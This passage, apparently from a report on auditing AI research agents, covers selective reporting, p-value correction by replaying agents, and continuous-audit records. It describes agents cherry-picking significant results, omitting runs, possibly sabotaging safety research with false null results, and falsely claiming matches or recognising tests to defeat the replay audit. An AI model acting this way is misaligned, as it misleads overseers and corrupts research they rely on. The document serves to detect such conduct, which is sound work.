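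| Bug fixes that favour the hypothesis ÷ all bug fixes | Nearly every fix favours it | Most bugs make a new method perform worse |

An auditor has to look for both too few and too many null results, which are results that find no clear effect. An agent trying to please its user may report too few, perhaps along with many p-values just below 0.05. An agent trying to hold back safety research may make useful safety methods look useless, which would produce too many.

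The bug-fix ratio is easy to misread because even honest fixes tend to favour the hypothesis. The new method usually has the newest code and the most bugs, and most bugs lower its score, so fixing them tends to raise it. If 80 of 100 fixes favoured the hypothesis, an auditor who expected an even split could rule out chance with great confidence, but that would not show that the agent was biased. A better test is whether the agent searches for bugs as often after a welcome result as after an unwelcome one.

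Accountants have also guessed wrong about which direction of change is suspicious. *Using Machine Learning to Detect Financial Statement Fraud* explains that Beneish designed all eight ratios so that a higher value would suggest manipulation. In the final formula, however, higher overheads and higher debt lower the score. Dechow and colleagues expected manipulators to inflate credit sales rather than cash sales, and were surprised to find that manipulators' cash sales grew more than twice as fast on average as other companies'.

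Beneish and Dechow's group could correct such guesses because regulators and journalists had identified many manipulators. The studies of research agents described so far include no comparable list of projects with a confirmed bias in one direction. Researchers could create one by planting biases in sound projects, but a score built on those might miss other kinds of bias.

All five ratios are therefore still proposals. The nearest precedent for the first is InnovationEval, where the researchers found the agents' repeated runs by reading transcripts and did not calculate a ratio across many projects. The files that agents submitted in *Into the Unknown* were mostly too incomplete to calculate such a ratio, so the count of launched runs would have to come from the platform.

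### Comparing over time, between models and between topics

Trend analysis is most useful when a laboratory changes something about how it works. If the share of runs that agents report falls from 60% to 30% in the month a laboratory switches to a new model, the auditor has good reason to examine the new model. But the laboratory may also have given the new model harder work. And if the old model had the same bias as the new one, the ratio would not change.

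Dechow and colleagues found a similar problem when they compared manipulators with their own earlier years. Accruals were already so high before the alleged misstatements that the two periods did not differ significantly, and the high accruals stood out only in comparison with other companies. Managers may have stretched the rules before breaking them, or they may have overinvested in growth that never came.

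Comparisons between models work best when they all do the same tasks. In *Into the Unknown*, every agent attempted the same problems, so differences in difficulty can't explain why some passed the integrity check far more often than others. An auditor could calculate the ratios in the table from the same kind of trial, although this check did not measure bias in one direction.

A laboratory could also assign its ordinary projects to two models at random, so that neither would tend to get the harder ones. A difference in null results would then reflect the models, though the less capable model might just fail more often. Lack of skill would be a likely explanation if one model had more null results on every topic, but the auditor would have a better reason to investigate if it had more only on safety.

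Comparisons between topics matter most if a model might bias only its safety research. They are also the easiest to misread, because nobody assigns topics to projects at random.

### A gap that difficulty explains

Suppose a laboratory's agents finish 300 safety projects and 300 projects on other topics, and 90 of the safety projects (30%) and 60 of the others (20%) give null results. If both groups had the same underlying null-result rate, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 0.5% of the time.

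Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, and an auditor might suspect that the agents are undermining safety research. But suppose that hard projects give null results 40% of the time and easy ones 10%, whatever the topic. If two thirds of the safety projects are hard, but only one third of the others are, honest agents would produce these results:

| Topic | Null results from hard projects | Null results from easy projects | Total |
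|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 40% of 200 = 80 | 10% of 100 = 10 | 90 |
| Other | 40% of 100 = 40 | 10% of 200 = 20 | 60 |

Difficulty explains the whole gap. Among hard projects, the rate is 40% for both topics, and among easy ones it is 10% for both. More data would not have corrected the auditor's mistake, because ten times as many projects with the same rates would only have made the p-value far smaller.

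Differences in difficulty can also hide a real bias. Suppose the proportions were reversed, so that only a third of the safety projects were hard. Honest agents would produce 60 null results on safety and 90 on other topics. If biased agents made 30 successful safety methods look useless, both groups would have 90 null results, and the auditor would see no gap.

Without a trusted baseline, an auditor can therefore use a ratio to detect a difference but not to identify its cause. In this example, the baseline is the share of null results that honest agents would produce on the same mix of projects, and the auditor can estimate it only with a fair measure of difficulty. Somebody other than the agent should rate the projects before they start. If the agent calls a project hard after it has failed, most null results will come from projects labeled hard, and adjusting for difficulty will make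 them look normal whether they resulted from sabotage or bad luck.

An imprecise adjustment can also make a test worse. Accountants have tried to estimate the accruals a company should have, given its industry and performance, and to treat only the excess as suspicious. Dechow and colleagues found that common versions of this method identified misstatements less well than plain accruals did, which they attribute to errors in the estimates.

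### When the baseline comes from the same model

In a laboratory where one model does most of the research, every baseline may share that model's bias. If the bias makes all new methods look two points better than they are, comparing this month with last month, or one topic with another, will not reveal it. The same model may also have rated the projects' difficulty and estimated how long the runs should take, so those figures may be biased too.

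Sunbeam similarly distorted its own baseline. According to the SEC's *Sunbeam Corporation*, management padded the charges for 1996 with at least $35 million in improper reserves and other items, then drew the reserves into income in 1997. This made 1996 look worse and 1997 look better, so a comparison of the two years' accounts would have overstated the improvement.

Rice Business' *company earnings out of sync with industry more likely to misreport* describes research that judged companies against the rest of their industry. A laboratory could likewise compare a suspected model's projects with similar ones run by people or by another company's model. Suppose the suspected model gets null results 30% of the time on safety and 20% of the time on other topics. If people get the same rates, the likely cause of the gap is that safety projects are harder. If people get null results 20% of the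 time on both, difficulty is a much weaker explanation.

These anchors have faults too. People also drop disappointing results, and they may choose easier projects than the ones they give to agents. Assigning projects at random would solve the second problem, but people would then have to do work that the laboratory would rather automate. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text and may make the same mistakes, so two models may both be wrong even when they agree. If they disagree, at least one of them has a problem.

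The anchor also has to be precise. With only 50 human-run projects on each side, the margin of error on the gap between the two rates would be about plus or minus 17 percentage points, too wide to distinguish a 10-point gap from none. A laboratory would need to keep running many projects without the suspected model, and to start before that model was doing most of the work.

An auditor can form some expectations without relying on another researcher's conclusions. Dechow and colleagues found that misstatements were more likely when a company's workforce shrank relative to its assets, possibly because the assets were overstated. Processor time could serve as a similar check in AI research, provided the agents can't alter the platform's records. It could help an auditor find unreported runs or an undertuned baseline, but it would not show how many null results to expect from honest safety research.

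## Can selective reporting by an AI agent be measured and corrected?

A platform's records of processor time may show that an agent ran far more analyses than it reported, but not how much its choice of which to report distorted the result. To measure the distortion, an auditor can look for patterns in a large set of reported p-values. Because the agent is a program, the auditor can also reset it, change the data and see whether it makes the same choices.

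### Why extra analyses make a p-value misleading

When there is no effect, an analysis chosen in advance gives a p-value of 0.05 or less about 5% of the time. If an agent tries 20 independent analyses, the chance of at least one such result is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Analyses of the same data usually overlap, which lowers the figure, but it stays well above 5%. A reader who sees only the significant analysis will interpret its p-value as if the agent had run no others.

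An agent can cause the same problem with a single test. Suppose it looks at the data, notices a larger effect among teenagers than adults and tests only the teenagers. It would have tested only the adults if their effect had looked larger. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) works through a mild case. An agent has two possible analyses and reports the first with a probability of 1 minus its p-value, so 90% of the time if the p-value is 0.10. When there is no effect, the first analysis is significant at the 5% level in 9.75% of the cases where the agent reports it, almost twice as often as it should be.

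### Patterns in large sets of p-values

Uri Simonsohn, Leif Nelson and Joseph Simmons introduced the p-curve in 2014 to judge whether selective reporting alone could explain a set of published findings. It shows how the significant p-values are spread between 0 and 0.05. If there are no real effects and nobody selects among analyses, these p-values are spread evenly, with a fifth below 0.01. In studies with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, about 74% of the significant p-values fall below 0.01 and only 3% between 0.04 and 0.05. Researchers who keep adjusting an analysis and stop as soon as it becomes significant produce the opposite pattern, with many p-values just under 0.05.

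A bunching test counts the p-values in two narrow bands, one on each side of the significance threshold, such as 0.045 to 0.05 and 0.05 to 0.055. Without selective reporting, the counts should be nearly equal, because the 0.05 threshold is only a convention. If an auditor finds 30 results just below the threshold and 12 just above, a split at least that skewed toward significance would happen by chance about 0.4% of the time.

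Both tests need many results with exact p-values. They also need a rule for choosing one p-value from each paper, because results from the same data are not independent. Many AI papers report accuracies without p-values. For these papers, an auditor could instead compare the number of narrow wins over the baseline with the number of narrow losses.

Bunching can also occur when authors are honest. If journals reject non-significant results, the published record will have a gap just above 0.05 even if no author reported selectively. A laboratory can avoid this problem by testing every report its agents file. Rounding 0.051 to 0.05 also moves results across the significance threshold, and a trial designed to stop once the evidence is strong enough can end close to its stopping threshold.

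The p-curve can also miss selection. An agent that runs 20 unrelated analyses of data with no effect and reports the smallest p-value will get a significant result 64% of the time. About 28% of those results will be below 0.01 and 13% between 0.04 and 0.05, a pattern that looks like weak evidence of a real effect. An agent that can run 20 analyses in minutes has little reason to stop at the first significant result, so reporting the smallest p-value may be the more common kind of selection.

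Agents' work shows some evidence of bunching. Gunsilius and colleagues ran one agent about 3,000 times on subsets of the same data and found a clear excess of p-values just below 0.05. They also ran the agent's original analysis on the same subsets, which let them trace most of the excess to the agent's search for alternatives, including other ways to measure the outcome.

### Agents asked for a compelling finding

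Gunsilius and colleagues simulated 100 trials of an employment programme to see how often agents report effects that don't exist. Each trial had 2,000 participants, half of them randomly assigned to the programme, and measured nine outcomes, such as earnings and health, after six and twelve months. The programme had no effect on any outcome. The researchers told each agent that its team needed "one compelling, defensible finding" for its next study. The agent could explore the data freely, but had to explain its choice and discuss how exploratory the finding was.

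| Agent | Reports with a significant main finding | Of these, opening says the finding fails, for example after correction | Of these, opening gives no concrete reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% | 1% | 85% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% | 18% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% | 65% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 54% | 35% |

The two Claude models often reported a finding and immediately cast doubt on it. Excluding those reports lowers the rates to about 97%, 72%, 26% and 25%, still far above 5%. The request also invited the agents to search, so these figures don't show what they would do with a narrower question.

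### Replaying the agent

Gunsilius and colleagues propose a way to measure how much an agent's choice of analysis depended on its results. The auditor saves the program the agent wrote for its chosen analysis, then draws many random subsets of the data, typically a tenth of the original size, and runs the program on each. A subset is favourable if the analysis gives a p-value at least as small as the one the agent reported, and unfavourable otherwise.

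The auditor then resets the agent, gives it one subset with the original instructions, and records whether it chooses the same analysis again. This is a replay. After many replays on both kinds of subset, the auditor knows three numbers:

- u, the p-value the agent originally reported
- a1, the share of replays on favourable subsets in which the agent chose the same analysis
- a0, the same share for unfavourable subsets

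The corrected p-value is

H = u·a1 / (u·a1 + (1 − u)·a0)

Suppose an agent reports a p-value of u = 0.04, and it chooses this analysis with probability a1 = 0.60 when the p-value is 0.04 or less and a0 = 0.25 otherwise. In 1,000 data sets with no real effect, about 40 will give a p-value of 0.04 or less, and the agent will choose the analysis in about 24 of those. It will also choose it in about 240 of the other 960. The corrected p-value is the share of these 264 chosen analyses that look at least as strong as the reported result, which is 24/264, or about 0.09, so the finding is no longer significant at the 5% level.

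The selection multiplier is the corrected p-value divided by the original one, here about 2.3. It equals the rate at which the agent chooses the analysis when the result is favourable (60%) divided by the rate at which it does so overall (26.4%). If the two rates are equal, the multiplier is 1 and the p-value doesn't change. A multiplier below 1 would mean that the agent tends to avoid the analysis when the result looks significant, perhaps to make a useful safety method look useless.

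The auditor has to draw the subsets without repeating any row, because an agent may notice duplicates and react to them. The more usual method, the bootstrap, draws rows with replacement and so creates duplicates. In early experiments, agents noticed that a subset didn't match the sample size in its documentation and spent time trying to reconcile the two, so the researchers updated the documentation for each subset. Small subsets help because the full data may favour the chosen analysis by chance, and a subset containing most of the data would favour it too.

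### How well the correction works

Gunsilius and colleagues first tested the method on a simple program that usually picked the smallest of six p-values. Because they knew its selection rule, they could calculate the correction exactly. With 100 replays on each kind of subset, the estimated correction led to the same verdict as the exact one in 98% of 400 data sets.

They then tested it on GPT-6-Luna, using simulated trials and data from three published economics experiments. In the data from the published experiments, they shuffled the treatment or invented one so that it could have no effect. They also added real effects to some simulated trials to see whether the correction would hide them. In the replay test, a finding counts as significant only if the upper end of a margin of error around the corrected p-value is below 0.05.

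| Data | Significant by the agent's own p-value | Significant after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated trials, no effect | 98.0% | 5.1% |
| Published experiments, no effect | 97.1% | 5.9% |
| Simulated trials, employment up 6.2 points | 100% | 49.5% |
| Simulated trials, employment up 9.6 points | 100% | 87.9% |

The correction removed nearly all the false findings. The first row covers only 99 data sets, so the 5.1% is compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 11%. The method also missed real effects. A test of employment chosen in advance would have detected the smaller effect 78.8% of the time and the larger one 99% of the time.

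In 19 of the 99 simulated trials without an effect, the agent never chose its original analysis again in 640 replays. In such cases the method cannot produce an estimate and treats the finding as not significant. This protects against false findings, but the auditor learns nothing about how the agent made its choice.

### Minimum wages and immigration

Gunsilius and colleagues next gave GPT-6-Luna the data from a 1994 study by the economists David Card and Alan Krueger. The data cover 410 fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and neighbouring Pennsylvania, before and after New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05. The researchers asked the agent to compare the changes in the two states and to lead with the most statistically compelling finding it could justify.

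The agent reported that the increase raised employment by about three full-time-equivalent workers per restaurant, with a p-value of 0.025. In 3,000 replays on subsets of 150 restaurants, it chose the same analysis 12.6% of the time when the result was favourable and 7.2% when it was not. The correction multiplied the p-value by 1.72, raising it to 0.043, with an upper limit of 0.052. The evidence is therefore weaker than reported and close to the borderline.

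Claude Sonnet 5.5 had a multiplier of 1.00 on the same task. It refused to lead with the most compelling result in 97% of its replays. It mentioned the original study in 19% of them, so the researchers disguised the data and ran the test again, but the multiplier barely changed. However, the same model reported significant findings in 74% of the simulated trials with no effect. An auditor can't assume that an agent that behaves well on one task will behave well on another.

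The second application used surveys of 154,921 people in 46 countries. A researcher supposedly working with pro-immigration groups asked GPT-6-Luna whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, and told it to lead with the most compelling finding. The agent tested six outcomes and chose support for government help for the unemployed, because "it has the clearest negative estimate". In its log, it had described this search as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision to stop or change the model".

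The replays contradicted that description. The agent chose the same analysis in 79 of 500 favourable replays and 32 of 500 unfavourable ones, a multiplier of 2.42. The correction raised the p-value from 0.012 to 0.030, but the finding remained significant. The finding also went against what the client hoped to hear, which suggests the agent was selecting for strong evidence, whichever side it supported.

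Agents sometimes try to correct their own p-values by counting the tests they ran. In the minimum-wage data, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 tests and raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70, whereas the replay correction gave 0.053. But its count depended on the data it saw, ranging from 12 to 1,252 tests on full-size data with shuffled state labels. The count also left out analyses it would have chosen on other data. In the simulated trials, three of the four agents corrected nearly all their significant findings, but at most a quarter of those reports gave the corrected p-value in the opening.

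### What replays cost

Most of the simulated results needed at least 240 replays each, and the two applications needed 1,000 and 3,000. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) report that each analysis of similar survey data took an older agent about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68. As a rough estimate, 240 replays would cost about $400 at that rate, and 3,000 would cost about $5,000. A laboratory could afford this for its most important findings, but not for every project.

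Gunsilius and colleagues reduce the number of replays by first sorting the subsets into two groups. Sorting takes little time, because an agent can take up to 157,000 times as long to choose an analysis as to run the resulting program. They then use a small pilot to decide how to divide the replays between the groups, which cut the number needed by a factor of three to five.

Replaying an agent that trains models would take far more compute. Each agent in InnovationEval had 3,000 GPU hours, so 240 replays would need 720,000 GPU hours. An auditor could save the trained models and resample only the test questions, but that would not show how the agent decides which models to train.

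### What the method takes on trust

Gunsilius and colleagues call one of their assumptions "trust your agent". After each replay, the agent describes its analysis and then judges whether that analysis matches the original. Under this assumption, the description is accurate, the code does what the agent says, and the judgement is right.

A hostile agent could exploit this by falsely claiming matches on unfavourable subsets. In the worked example, doing so often enough to raise a0 from 0.25 to 0.60 would make the multiplier 1 and leave the p-value at 0.04.

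An auditor does not have to rely on the agent's word for all of this. In the minimum-wage application, a second model checked the matches, but it compared only the two descriptions and was told to ignore the code, so it could not have caught a false description. An auditor could instead retrieve the program that each replay actually ran from the platform's records, then run both it and the original on several new data sets. The estimates should match on every data set if the two programs perform the same analysis, and will almost always differ on at least one if they do not.

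An auditor can also check that the original program gives valid p-values by running it on data with no effect. When the researchers did this for programs from their simulations, between 4.1% and 5.9% of the results were significant, close to the expected 5%.

The assumption that the agent behaves the same way when replayed is harder to replace. Each replay in the study started in a folder with no sign of earlier runs. But an agent might recognise the data, as Claude Sonnet 5.5 sometimes did, or suspect a test because the sample is small. It could then choose its original analysis every time, which would also give a multiplier of 1. Reading the program it ran would not help, because the match would be real. None of the experiments included an agent trying to deceive the auditor.

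Even an honest agent may behave differently on a tenth of the data, where a moderate effect that guided its choice in the full data may be undetectable. More replays can't correct this, because they only measure the agent's behaviour on small subsets more precisely. The method also requires data that divide into independent units, such as people or restaurants, which excludes most time series. Replaying the agent tests only the agent's choices, so it will not reveal that a person read five reports and published the best one.

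The multiplier measures only whether a choice depends on the results, which is its most serious limitation for an auditor of diffuse bias. An agent that always compares its method with a weak baseline will do the same on every subset, so the multiplier will be 1 however misleading the comparison is.

### When the verdict changes but the estimates do not

An agent can also bias a conclusion without favouring particular estimates. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Code (running Opus 4.7) and Codex (running GPT-5.5) each test the same claim about immigration and welfare 20 times. With a neutral prompt, Claude Code concluded that the data supported the claim in 2 runs. When told to select the results that best fitted the claim, it reached that conclusion in 18.

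Its estimates changed much less. The share that significantly favoured the claim rose from 18.7% to 26.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. Codex's supportive verdicts rose only from 3 to 5. Just telling the agents that they believed the claim had little effect on either one's verdicts, and their average estimates did not shift.

Alizadeh and colleagues attribute Claude Code's change to missing decision rules, such as "support the claim if four of six estimates are negative and significant". Under the confirmatory prompt, 12 of its 20 plans had no such rule, compared with 9 under the neutral one. But at most 12 of the 18 supportive verdicts can have come from plans without a rule, so at least 6 of the 8 runs with a rule also supported the claim. Stating a rule was evidently not enough to prevent the change. The number of conclusions that quoted a rule from the plan fell from 10 to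 2, so the agent may often not have applied the rules it had written.

A p-curve of all the estimates would probably miss this kind of bias. The replay method would probably miss it too, because it records only which analysis the agent chose, not what it concluded. A simpler safeguard is to fix the decision rule in advance and have a separate program apply it to the saved estimates. The auditor can then count how often the agent's conclusion differs from the program's, and in which direction.

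### How unusual is the chosen analysis?

The replay method keeps the instructions fixed and changes the data, whereas Miao and colleagues' "agentic bootstrap" gives many agents the same data and question but different personas. The researchers record every analysis the agents try and see where a reported result falls among them. Their m-value is the probability that another reasonable analysis would give a result at least as extreme. If 2% of the analyses give an estimate at least as high as the reported one, the m-value is 0.04, because the calculation doubles the share in the smaller tail to cover both directions.

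They developed it after finding that an agent's stated beliefs could steer its results. Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents with opposing personas each tried 100 statistical models and reported one. On the immigration question, the gap between the two sides' average estimates was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views. Shuffling the data to remove any real relationship reduced the gap but did not eliminate it. Part of the gap arose because the two sides explored different models, and part because each then chose a result that suited its persona.

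Reviewers could rarely have caught this. Across four research questions, an AI reviewer found no major error in 137 of 160 analyses, and most of the human experts who read a sample of 40 passed 31 of them.

Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the immigration experiment and got similar results with Claude Sonnet 4.6. But with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, none of either model's 40 agents reported a significant result in its persona's direction. Newer agents may resist steering by persona, although GPT-6-Luna still selected for significance when asked for a compelling finding.

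The m-value depends on which agents supply the comparison. Adding agents with extreme views would make an extreme result look ordinary. GPT-6-Luna's immigration finding had an unremarkable m-value of 0.23, even though the replays showed clear selection. The two methods measure different things, so an auditor could use both. Comparing an agent's analyses with those of other agents might reveal a persistent bad habit that replays would miss, unless the other agents share it.

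### When an AI labels the data

In some experiments, a language model also produces the data, for instance by labelling thousands of replies as harmful or harmless. An agent can then change the result by rewording the labelling prompt, before any statistical analysis begins. To measure how easy this is, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, had 18 models label texts for 37 tasks from published social science, then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses whose answers they knew from human labels.

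By choosing among the models and a few paraphrased prompts, a researcher could get a significant result for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real effect, and hide 98.1% of the real effects. Even researchers with no preferred outcome would reach a wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses using the best models, more often by missing a real effect than by finding one that didn't exist. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones probably make fewer errors.

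People can label a sample by hand as a check. Baumann and colleagues found that using 100 human labels alone gave a false-positive rate of about 10%, compared with 30% to 40% for uncorrected mixtures of human and AI labels. Statistical corrections brought the rate down to the intended level, but raised the rate of missed real effects by up to 60 percentage points. An auditor who replays the agent would also have to repeat the labelling on each subset. Otherwise the auditor would be treating labels from a tuned prompt as sound data.

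Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, suggest that researchers commit to using a labelling model that hasn't been released yet. Ordinary preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before collecting data, offers little protection against p-hacking with an existing model, because they can try every prompt on it first. Under the proposed protocol, they publish the prompt, the settings and a list of eligible model families, then use the first eligible model released afterwards. In the study, the median wait for that model would have been about ten days.

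They tested 11 prompts and settings on 20 models. In one task, models looked for AI-written text among 100 peer reviews from 2020, presumably all written by people. In 23 cases a model labelled at least three reviews as AI-written, and in 17 of those the next model did not. In the other task, models judged which of two days' meals had fewer calories and should have chosen the later day about half the time. In 44 cases a model showed a false effect by choosing the later day at least 53% of the time, and in 32 of those the effect disappeared with the next model. In the part of the study the researchers had preregistered themselves, 6 of 7 false effects disappeared.

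The calorie result is weaker evidence than it looks. A model that guessed at random would score at least 53 out of 100 about 31% of the time, so about 69% of such results would disappear with the next model by chance alone, close to the 73% in the study. The peer reviews are better evidence, but 23 cases is a small sample.

The protocol also works only if nobody can try the next model early. An AI company's own research agents may have access to its unreleased models, so the company would have to use another developer's model for the final labels. Even then, the protocol would not remove an error that successive models share.

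## How does continuous auditing work, and what records would an AI research pipeline have to keep?

To count an agent's unreported runs, or find out which program it ran in a replay, an auditor needs records that the agent could not have altered. Continuous auditing systems collect records as the work happens. Researchers have designed such systems since the late 1980s, mostly for billing, purchasing and payments.

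### From yearly samples to daily checks

In *Continuous Auditing of Database Applications*, first published in 1989, Groomer and Murthy (2018) proposed embedded audit modules. These are sections of code inside a company's ordinary software that continually save information an auditor may need. The auditor reads this information through a separate interface.

AT&T took a less intrusive approach with a system that Miklos Vasarhelyi and Fern Halper described in 1991. *The CPAS / CCM experiences* (Vasarhelyi, 1996) explains that audit code inside a large operational system can slow it down. The team instead had the company's mainframes send copies of their regular reports to a separate workstation. Software there extracted figures such as the number of bills due, the number held back because of errors and the total amount billed, and raised an alarm if a figure broke a set standard. Tests that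 auditors had run once a year could now run every day.

The same choice arises with research agents. Audit code in an agent's workspace could record every step, but the agent might be able to edit it or switch it off. Copies of the platform's job and billing records contain less detail but are much harder for the agent to change.

### Capture, compare, investigate, update

A test for duplicate payments shows how continuous auditing works. The software copies the supplier's name, invoice number and amount for each payment and compares them with earlier payments. If all three match, it flags the payment as an exception, which is a record that breaks a rule or differs too much from a prediction. An auditor then looks up the two invoices. The company may have paid one invoice twice, or the supplier may restart its invoice numbers every January and charge the same fee each time. In the second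 case, the auditor adds the invoice date to the rule to prevent the same false alarm.

Continuous auditing seldom tests transactions the instant they occur. *Continuous Auditing and Monitoring*, a 2025 guide from the Institute of Internal Auditors, suggests testing for duplicate payments daily but testing purchase cards monthly, after the card companies send their statements.

The guide also distinguishes continuous monitoring, which managers do to keep their own processes under control, from continuous auditing, which independent auditors do. The two often use the same tests. If managers monitor a process thoroughly, auditors can test it less and check the monitoring instead, for example by reviewing how managers responded to exceptions and who can change the software. Auditors who take over the monitoring risk their independence, because they would be auditing their own work.

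By this definition, a laboratory is monitoring when it screens its own agents' transcripts, and an outside evaluator is auditing when they test whether the screening works and whether anyone acts on its alerts.

### Equations that link one process to the next

Many of the most useful tests compare successive stages of a process. Vasarhelyi gives the example of a fictitious company that bills long-distance telephone calls. Call records arrive on tapes, and the company combines an average of 2.3 tapes into one dataset of about 130,000 calls. A call costs 71 cents on average, and 47% of them get a 25% discount. Each tape should therefore produce about $35,400 in bills:

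(130,000 / 2.3) × $0.71 × (1 − 0.25 × 0.47) ≈ $35,400

If 100 tapes produce only $3 million in bills instead of the expected $3.54 million, the auditor can compare the counts at each stage to find where calls were lost. Vasarhelyi calls the relationships between these counts continuity equations. An average ratio can mislead if it combines different groups. In the example, the ratio of tapes to datasets is 2.7 for one type of telephone company and 0.7 for another, so a change in the mix of companies would change the overall ratio even if nothing had gone wrong.

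Kogan, Alles and colleagues (2014), in *Design and Evaluation of a Continuous Data Level Auditing System*, applied this idea to a large health care provider's procurement data, where the linked processes were ordering supplies, receiving them and paying for them. The system's first layer checked records against fixed rules. The second used statistical models to predict activity in each process from earlier activity in that process and the others. The researchers planted errors in the data and measured the models' false-positive rate and false-negative rate (the share of errors missed).

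A simplified example shows how the two rates depend on each other. Suppose 70% of a hospital's orders arrive after two days and the rest after three. The expected value of the goods received on day t is then

R(t) = 0.7 × O(t − 2) + 0.3 × O(t − 3)

where O is the value of the orders placed on a given day. If the hospital orders $100,000 of supplies on Monday and $120,000 on Tuesday, it should receive $114,000 of goods on Thursday. Honest totals differ from the prediction by a standard deviation of $12,000, and the differences follow a bell curve. The table shows what happens if someone adds a false receipt of $12,000 or $36,000.

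| Gap that triggers an alarm | Honest days flagged | $12,000 error missed | $36,000 error missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than $24,000 | 4.6% | 84% | 16% |
| More than $36,000 | 0.3% | 98% | 50% |

In 250 working days, the lower threshold produces about 11 false alarms and the higher threshold produces fewer than one. Neither is good at detecting the smaller error.

Kogan and colleagues also simulated auditors who investigated anomalies daily and corrected the errors they found before the next prediction. In the hospital example, a false order of $36,000 on Tuesday would raise the prediction for Thursday by $25,200. If nobody corrected the order, accurate receipts on Thursday would still trigger an alarm more than half the time. They concluded that continuous auditing of complete data can give better results, but only if auditors change how they work.

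### Too many alarms

*Addressing the Exception Prioritization Problem in Continuous Auditing Systems With Thresholding* (Svanberg, Öhman and colleagues, 2025) attributes the limited use of continuous auditing partly to the number of exceptions it produces. If a company makes 500,000 payments and a rule wrongly flags 1% of them, the auditors get 5,000 false alarms. At twenty minutes each, investigating them would take one person about a working year.

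Auditors may ignore the alarms or switch them off. *Reducing Barriers to Adoption of CCM Through Alarm Management* (Best, Singh and Halliday, 2023) reports that the internal IT audit department of Siemens in the United States worried about this. In a pilot at Siemens, Alles, Brennan and colleagues arranged the alarms in a hierarchy and sent each one to people in the appropriate role (*Continuous Monitoring of Business Process Controls*, 2006). AT&T's experience had already suggested four levels: faults in the audit system itself, operational problems for managers, exceptions for auditors, and crises for top management.

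Another solution is to rank exceptions. In some systems, auditors give each rule a suspicion score and investigate the transactions with the highest scores first. Svanberg and colleagues object that such rules take a lot of work to write and may not suit another organisation. In a pilot project at a Swedish government pensions agency, they used machine learning to estimate the probability that each record was wrong. Auditors investigate only the records above a threshold, which they can raise or lower to match the time they have. But the model has to learn from past records that someone has classified as right or wrong, and few such records exist for research agents.

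Ranking also makes diffuse bias harder to detect. If each distortion is small, the exceptions it causes will be near the bottom of the list, and nobody will look at them. An auditor should therefore add up the low-ranked discrepancies by model and topic, and note which conclusion each one favours. The next section explains the statistics for repeated checking that this requires.

A large number of alarms can also mean that the process itself is faulty. One of the six Australian assurance professionals whom Best and colleagues interviewed said that widespread failure to follow procedures can generate so many alarms that people switch them off. Agents' papers present a similar problem, since most submissions to *Into the Unknown* failed the integrity check. A laboratory in that position should first change how its agents write reports, for example by having software insert the numbers. Otherwise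 it will have to investigate thousands of mismatches one by one.

### The records an AI pipeline would need

A cryptographic hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents. Any change to the file will almost certainly change the hash, so an auditor who has the original hash can tell whether someone altered the file later. The table lists the records an auditor would need for each experiment.

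| Record | What the platform should save | What the auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Planned comparisons and decision rule, with the time of filing | Whether the agent changed the question after seeing results |
| Runs | An entry for every run launched, including crashed and cancelled ones | Whether the report leaves any out |
| Code | A copy and hash of the exact version, with all settings | Whether the code does what the report describes |
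| Seed | The number that fixes the run's random choices | Whether a repeat gives the same result, and how many seeds the agent tried |
| Data split | The examples used for training, validation and testing | Whether test data leaked into training, or the agent swapped the dataset |
| Compute | Processor time from the billing system | Whether there were runs missing from the log |
| Results | The original output files and their hashes | Whether they support the reported numbers |
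| Selection | Which runs the agent included or excluded, when and why | Whether the exclusions favour one conclusion |

The platform has to write most of these records itself and store them where agents can add entries but not change or delete them. Only the agent can give the reason for excluding a run, but the platform can record when the agent gave it, which would show whether the agent had already seen the result.

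This kind of storage protects records only once they are written, so it would also preserve a false score from the agent's own program. A stronger arrangement is for the agent to hand its trained model to a separate service that runs the test and records the score.

### Linked equations for experiments

With these records, an auditor can write continuity equations for research.

| Expected relationship | What a gap may mean |
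|---|---|
| Experiments planned = experiments started + experiments openly dropped | The agent skipped part of the plan |
| Processor time billed = total time of the logged runs | Some runs are missing from the log |
| Answers recorded = test questions × evaluations | The agent tested on fewer questions than it reported |
| Runs finished = runs reported + runs listed as excluded | The agent reported selectively |

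If the auditor had counted experiments from the original plan, the first equation would have exposed the four unstarted experiments that Claude Fable 5's own checking program missed. The third would have shown that The AI Scientist v2 used a small sample of the supplied data.

Three of these relationships are exact counts, so the auditor doesn't have to allow for random variation as they would with the hospital's orders and deliveries. False alarms would come mainly from faulty logging, or from the agent mentioning a run under a different name. Billed time can differ slightly from logged time because of start-up and rounding.

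### One experiment, from plan to correction

Suppose an agent tests whether a new training method makes a model refuse more harmful requests. The agent files a plan for three runs with the new method and three with the baseline, each tested on the same 1,000 requests. The platform then records nine finished runs with the new method, three with the baseline, and two crashes.

The 12 finished runs took eight hours each and the crashed ones took five in total, which matches the 101 hours billed. The platform also saved 12,000 answers, the right number for 12 runs. The agent reports that the new method refused 82.9% of the requests, averaged over three runs, compared with 81.2% for the baseline.

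The last equation fails because twelve runs finished, but the report covers only six and lists no exclusions. The system therefore raises an exception for the other six.

The agent may have had a good reason to leave out six of its runs, such as finding a bug and repeating the experiment with corrected code. In that case, it should have mentioned the earlier runs but was right not to include them in the average. To check, the investigator compares the code hashes. All nine runs of the new method used the same code, settings and data, and differed only in their seeds. Their average is 81.4%, and the three reported runs are the three highest. The improvement is therefore 0.2 percentage points, not 1.7.

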